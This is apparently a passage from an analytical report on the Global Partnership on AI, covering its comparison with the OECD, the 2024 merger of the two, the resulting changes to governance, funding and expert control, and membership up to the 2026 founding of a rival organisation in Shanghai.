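Wyckoff's most pointed evidence is what the OECD achieved over the same period. He credits the organisation and its ONE AI network of outside experts with a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems, work on defining and tracking AI incidents, and a growing collection of tools for problems such as biased training data. The dates broadly fit, since the OECD launched ONE AI in 2020, the year GPAI began, and published a framework for comparing tools for trustworthy AI in June 2021 and the classification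 scheme in February 2022. The definition is a weaker example because its first version appeared in the OECD's 2019 Recommendation, before GPAI existed.

Comparing GPAI with the OECD is partly unfair. GPAI's rules left "high-level" work to others, and definitions and classification schemes are close to that kind of work, so GPAI's experts can hardly be blamed for not writing a standard definition of AI. The collection of tools is a fairer comparison, because GPAI's job was to help people apply agreed principles. The OECD had a usable framework for tools within a year of GPAI's launch.

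The OECD's advantage probably came more from its organisation than from the quality of its experts. Its permanent staff could turn expert advice into a document and take it to a committee of government officials who already met to discuss AI policy. GPAI's Secretariat stayed out of the substance of the experts' work, so nobody was responsible for taking finished reports to ministries.

Wyckoff also co-wrote *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), which favours having many overlapping AI bodies and argues that duplication creates "natural experiments", some of which will fail. By that reasoning, running GPAI alongside the OECD's own programme was not a mistake in itself, even if Wyckoff is right that the experiment went badly.

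### Replies from GPAI's side

Shields excused the early years by saying that the organisation had been "finding its feet in the grips of the global pandemic". This is partly convincing, since the first summit took place entirely online and newly appointed experts had little chance to meet officials informally. But it does not explain the Steering Committee's secrecy or the conflicting views of the mandate.

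In its defence, CEIMIA reported 203 international partnerships, each involving a contribution of money or other resources to a project, and collaborations with 23 governments, some of them outside GPAI. It also said it had met or exceeded its performance targets. The partnerships are hard to reconcile with the claim that outsiders had no way to contribute. Meeting the targets is less persuasive evidence, because the centre chose its own indicators, which included the number of its social media posts.

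Wyckoff himself offers the best reply. He calls the near-doubling of GPAI's membership its "most demonstrable success" and credits Canada and France for it. The governments that kept applying to join presumably saw some value in GPAI.

But by Wyckoff's own account, GPAI had attracted members by keeping expectations about money low, so the policy that helped it grow also left it short of dependable funds. Growth also took up ministers' time. Backovsky and Bryson recall that members spent "an inordinate amount of time" in Tokyo trying and failing to persuade one member to accept another country's application.

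## The 2024 merger with the OECD: what was decided and what changed

On 13 December 2023, ministers meeting in New Delhi pledged to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". In July 2024, they met there again and announced that GPAI would merge with the OECD.

Jain, in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence*, reports that India and other members, including the United Kingdom, France and Japan, discussed the December declaration for four hours before all 29 members agreed to it. In the text that GPAI published, ministers also called the partnership a "nodal initiative" for global co-operation on AI and made sustainable agriculture a new priority. They promised to adopt suitable projects at home, as the experts had asked in 2022. The summit had 3,000 participants, according to the Slovenian government's *Slovenia at Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence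 Summit in India* (2023).

But the agreement that housed GPAI's Secretariat at the OECD was due to end that same month, and members had failed to negotiate a new one. Ministers therefore pledged independence without knowing who would employ the staff. They also said in the same paragraph that GPAI should work more with the OECD and other bodies to "avoid duplication of efforts", so the merger contradicted the declaration less directly than the dates suggest.

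### Six months to find a home

The hosting agreement was a memorandum between Canada, France and the OECD. The Secretariat's June 2024 concept note for ministers does not explain why talks on replacing the memorandum failed. Members supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, and a working group of 18 interested members began meeting in January to decide what should follow.

On 7 March the group gave the Executive Council two options. GPAI could keep its existing structure and move the Secretariat out of the OECD, or form a new joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The officials chose the joint body that day and asked the group to work out the rules. They wanted the new body to keep GPAI's identity, include a broad range of countries, serve its members, and allow for expert involvement and different kinds of output.

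The Executive Council approved the plan on 4 June, on condition that the Secretariat clarify the role of the centres. One member, whom the Secretariat does not name, then asked for clearer wording on equal standing and on control of the budget. Officials agreed the final text on 26 June. Ministers had until 28 June, two days before the extension ran out, to comment in writing, and silence counted as approval.

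Members had already agreed to the merger when ministers met in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024. India chaired GPAI that year, and NICT (2024), the Japanese research institute that hosts the Tokyo centre, calls the meeting an "ad-hoc summit". In the declaration released by GPAI (2024), ministers recalled their pledge of independence and announced the integrated partnership with the OECD.

### The case for each option

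The Secretariat did not record the arguments for either option, but they are fairly easy to infer. Moving the Secretariat elsewhere would have honoured the December pledge most directly. Experts would have kept their votes on the Steering Committee and their freedom to publish under GPAI's name without government approval. The six member countries outside the OECD would not have had to work under its rules.

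However, members would have needed to find a host, staff and money in less than four months, or ask for another extension. A new host would also have done little about the experts' main complaint, that they had no regular contact with the officials who might use their work.

The OECD could offer a permanent staff, a budget and a working party of officials who already dealt with AI policy. Of GPAI's 28 member countries, 22 also belonged to the OECD and were supporting two overlapping networks of experts, which is roughly what Lynne Parker had warned about in 2020. A joint body would end that duplication and bring in 16 more countries at once. Given the deadline, the case for a joint body looks stronger, although its main drawback was that it left the experts less independent. The Secretariat's claims about efficiency deserve some caution, because it worked at the OECD and would have lost its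 role under the other option.

India's position is the only one with much documentation. Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024) describes six months of negotiations in which India's IT ministry tried to bring the OECD countries into GPAI. Citing unnamed government insiders, it reports that the United States, France, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Argentina had agreed. The headline wrongly calls GPAI a future "global AI regulator", as the merger gave it no regulatory powers. But the article suggests how India could reconcile the merger with the pledge, because it describes GPAI as absorbing the OECD's members. Neither Firstpost nor the Secretariat identifies any government that preferred the other option.

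### Equal footing, under OECD rules

The concept note changed who decides, who pays and who answers for GPAI's reports:

| | Before July 2024 | Integrated partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 28 countries and the EU | 44 countries and the EU at launch |
| Contested decisions | Usually a two-thirds majority | Consensus |
| Main working body | Executive Council of officials | Plenary of all members, at least twice a year |
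| Experts' formal role | Votes on the Steering Committee, shared with other non-government members | Observers in the Plenary, and seats on a Steering Group that prepares decisions but takes none |
| Responsibility for a GPAI report | The experts | The Plenary, which must approve it |
| Annual contribution | €54,000 | €20,000 for members outside the OECD |

The Council remains the meeting of ministers. It gives general direction and endorses what the Plenary has done.

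"Equal footing" means that whether a member belongs to the OECD should make no difference in any part of GPAI's work. Decisions require consensus, so Senegal or Serbia can block one as easily as the United States can. The Secretariat was also arranging for nationals of every member to be eligible for its jobs. A country outside the OECD has co-chaired the partnership every year since the merger: India in 2024, Serbia in 2025 and Singapore in 2026.

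Members are less equal on financial matters. GPAI follows the OECD's rules of procedure and financial regulations. Its members approve the GPAI budget, but that budget becomes part of the OECD's overall budget, which the OECD's members adopt.

Under the new fee, GPAI also depends heavily on the OECD for funding. The six member countries outside the OECD together owed €120,000 a year, less than a tenth of what the old fee could raise from 29 members, and the OECD's core budget was to cover most of the rest. The Secretariat no longer has to rely on a series of short agreements, but a later separation from the OECD would be very difficult.

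### Two routes for a report

Experts who want to publish advice to governments as a GPAI report, for example on sharing public data with AI developers, first need a subject that fits the work programme the Plenary has approved. The Secretariat drafts an outline with them and takes it to the Steering Group and then the Plenary for comments. It then writes the full document in consultation with the experts and returns it to the Plenary. If every member agrees, the Plenary clears the report for publication with the GPAI and OECD logos.

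The other route is for projects outside the work programme. The experts describe their proposal to members through the Secretariat, and members have three weeks to comment on it and on the use of an "affiliated brand", a separate logo and design showing a link to GPAI. The rules don't mention a vote or specify what happens if a government objects. GPAI's budget pays for none of the work, so the experts need a centre, a government or an outside funder to pay for it.

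The centres' Government Data Sharing Roadmap, which gives public institutions tools for sharing data responsibly, follows this second route. It can proceed without waiting for more than 40 governments to agree on a text, but it does not have their approval.

Experts gained a good deal from the first route. Officials now see a report while it is still an outline, and the Secretariat must get it through a committee of governments. The co-chairs of the expert working groups attend the Plenary. Experts no longer serve fixed terms. They also joined a larger community when GPAI's four groups merged with ONE AI's six, which covered subjects such as AI incidents, computing and climate.

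The experts lost control over their reports. Under the old rules, governments could refuse a project but had no vote on its findings. Now one government can keep a finding it dislikes out of a GPAI report, and the Secretariat, not the experts, writes the final draft. This may matter little for a guide to data sharing, but it could matter a lot for a study of how members use AI, or for a proposal as demanding as the 2023 one on detection mechanisms. Experts can still publish under the affiliated brand, which offers some protection, but without the standing that made Plenary approval attractive.

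### Belgrade and the transitional year

The first Plenary took place on 12 and 13 November 2024, and ministers held a Council meeting in Belgrade on 4 December. The declaration from GPAI (2024) confirmed that the partnership's official name remained GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". It listed subjects for future work, from employment and data governance to biotechnology, but set no deadlines or targets. The Secretariat was still preparing the 2025 work plan.

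The need for consensus had already limited what members could say. In July, ministers had reaffirmed their commitment to both the OECD Recommendation on AI and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. When someone in Belgrade suggested mentioning the UNESCO text, the chair replied that members were "not fully aligned", according to GPAI's record of the meeting. The final declaration omits it. The record does not include the objectors' names, so they may have been new members or existing members who had changed their minds.

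One delegation also needed more time for its internal approvals. EU governments cleared the text on 19 December (Council of the EU, *End of written procedure*, 2024). A week later, the Serbian news agency Tanjug (2024) reported that all 44 countries and the EU had consented.

France, with Serbia and Slovakia, hosted another GPAI ministerial meeting in Paris in early 2025. Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers* reports that Emmanuel Macron, Justin Trudeau and the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, presented the conclusions. Their involvement was a sign of political interest, at least from the two founding governments.

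Slovakia planned a GPAI summit in Bratislava on 25 and 26 November 2025, at which ministers would adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" and set directions for 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025). Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes a different programme for those days, consisting of a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on education and skills. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists nothing for 2025. Either the GPAI Council did not meet in Bratislava or it met without adopting the planned text.

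The OECD called 2025 a "transitional year" for GPAI in *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community's Innovation Workshop*. That excuses some delay, since the Secretariat had two sets of working groups to combine. But a year without a ministerial declaration is a weak start for a merger that was supposed to make the partnership more efficient.

The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit, with Singapore and South Korea as chairs. According to GPAI's (2026) summary, ministers praised the "success of the integrated partnership", welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as members and discussed priorities for the work plan. The list of priorities is more useful than the praise, which is weak evidence because the ministers were judging their own decision.

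### Whose work carries the GPAI name

Much of that list continues work the OECD was already doing. The ministers wanted to expand the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, which tracks national policies and is part of the observatory the OECD launched in 2020, and to add entries to the OECD's existing catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. They also asked for improvements to the Hiroshima reporting framework, under which developers of advanced AI voluntarily describe how they manage risks. That framework follows a code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023.

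Other items are more plausibly GPAI's own. Agriculture became a GPAI priority in the December 2023 declaration, before the merger. The planned study of agentic AI (systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision) is newer, as is a policy toolkit for countries inside and outside the partnership. GPAI's members can reasonably take some credit for choosing both. Slovakia's summit plan also mentioned SAFE, a GPAI project on the safety and assurance of generative AI. In January 2025 the head of the Tokyo centre, Yuko Harayama, told the OECD's science and technology director that the centre would pursue SAFE in close collaboration with the OECD (NICT, 2025).

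The Hiroshima reporting framework has reached version 2.0, and the OECD has begun a series of posts analysing companies' submissions under it, starting with *Inside AI risk management*. The OECD would probably have maintained this framework, its policy database and its catalogue without GPAI, so their inclusion in GPAI's plan is not evidence that the merger produced new tools. It does show that a wider group of governments now helps to direct them, which has some value.

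The applied projects that once defined GPAI have mostly moved to the centres, which their own governments still fund. When it announced the merger, the OECD (2024) promised that the centres would "continue to take an active role", and each has a seat on the Steering Group. But they no longer run the working groups, because the Secretariat coordinates the combined expert community.

Japan proposed the newest centre, in Tokyo, in December 2023 to support research in line with the Hiroshima principles and to provide evidence for policy on generative AI. NICT's *Establishment of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024) announced its opening on 1 July 2024, two days before ministers announced the merger. The centre was meant to support GPAI's experts, but the Secretariat was about to take over much of that work.

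The three centres now run "GPAI Associated Projects", as the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* calls them, and the 2026 work plan includes nine. Some continue earlier GPAI work. The future of work group began involving students in 2021, and the centres now run student projects on three continents. VIADUCT, a project on removing barriers to sharing data for AI training, addresses a problem the innovation group studied in 2022. In May 2025 the Tokyo centre hosted a workshop where more than 170 people, in 12 groups, designed new projects. Two followed in 2026, one on AI for different languages and cultures and one on an open platform for sharing good practice.

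This division of labour nearly reverses the original design. GPAI was set up to make practical tools and leave high-level policy to the OECD and others. Its name now refers primarily to policy work that governments approve by consensus, while the practical projects carry a secondary brand and receive no money from GPAI's budget. The arrangement settles the old argument about whether experts should advise on policy by allowing them to do so, provided that governments control what GPAI publishes.

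### Who joined, and who signed in Shanghai

The merger enlarged GPAI from 28 countries to 44, and all 16 countries that joined in July 2024 were OECD members. The share of member countries from outside the OECD therefore fell from about 21% (6 of 28) to 14% (6 of 44). Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica were among the new members and broadened the membership in Latin America, but Senegal remained the only African member.

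Firstpost reported that India wanted GPAI to have 65 member countries by February 2025. In February 2026 it had 46, plus the EU. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, applicants must still accept the OECD's values, and must also show that they can nominate knowledgeable experts and pay the €20,000 fee. The fee is unlikely to be the main obstacle for most governments, which must also win the consent of every existing member.

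The old condition of a "proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights" also remains. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, does not seem to have met this condition on any strict reading. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026) presents membership as a way to shape international standards and attract investment. Admission requires consensus, so no member blocked Saudi Arabia, including the United States, which had joined in 2020 partly to oppose authoritarian uses of AI. Saudi Arabia's admission makes GPAI more diverse but weakens the idea that its members share democratic values.

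On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create an alternative forum, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed a year earlier. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among them, along with Brazil and Serbia. Brazil and Serbia also belong to GPAI, which Serbia had co-chaired the year before. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) describes the new body as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter.

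Brazil and Serbia were not necessarily dissatisfied with GPAI, since a government can sensibly belong to both GPAI and the Shanghai organisation, which is too new for anyone to compare their results. GPAI's limited reach is clearer in Africa. Ten African countries signed as founding members in Shanghai, whereas GPAI has attracted one in six years.
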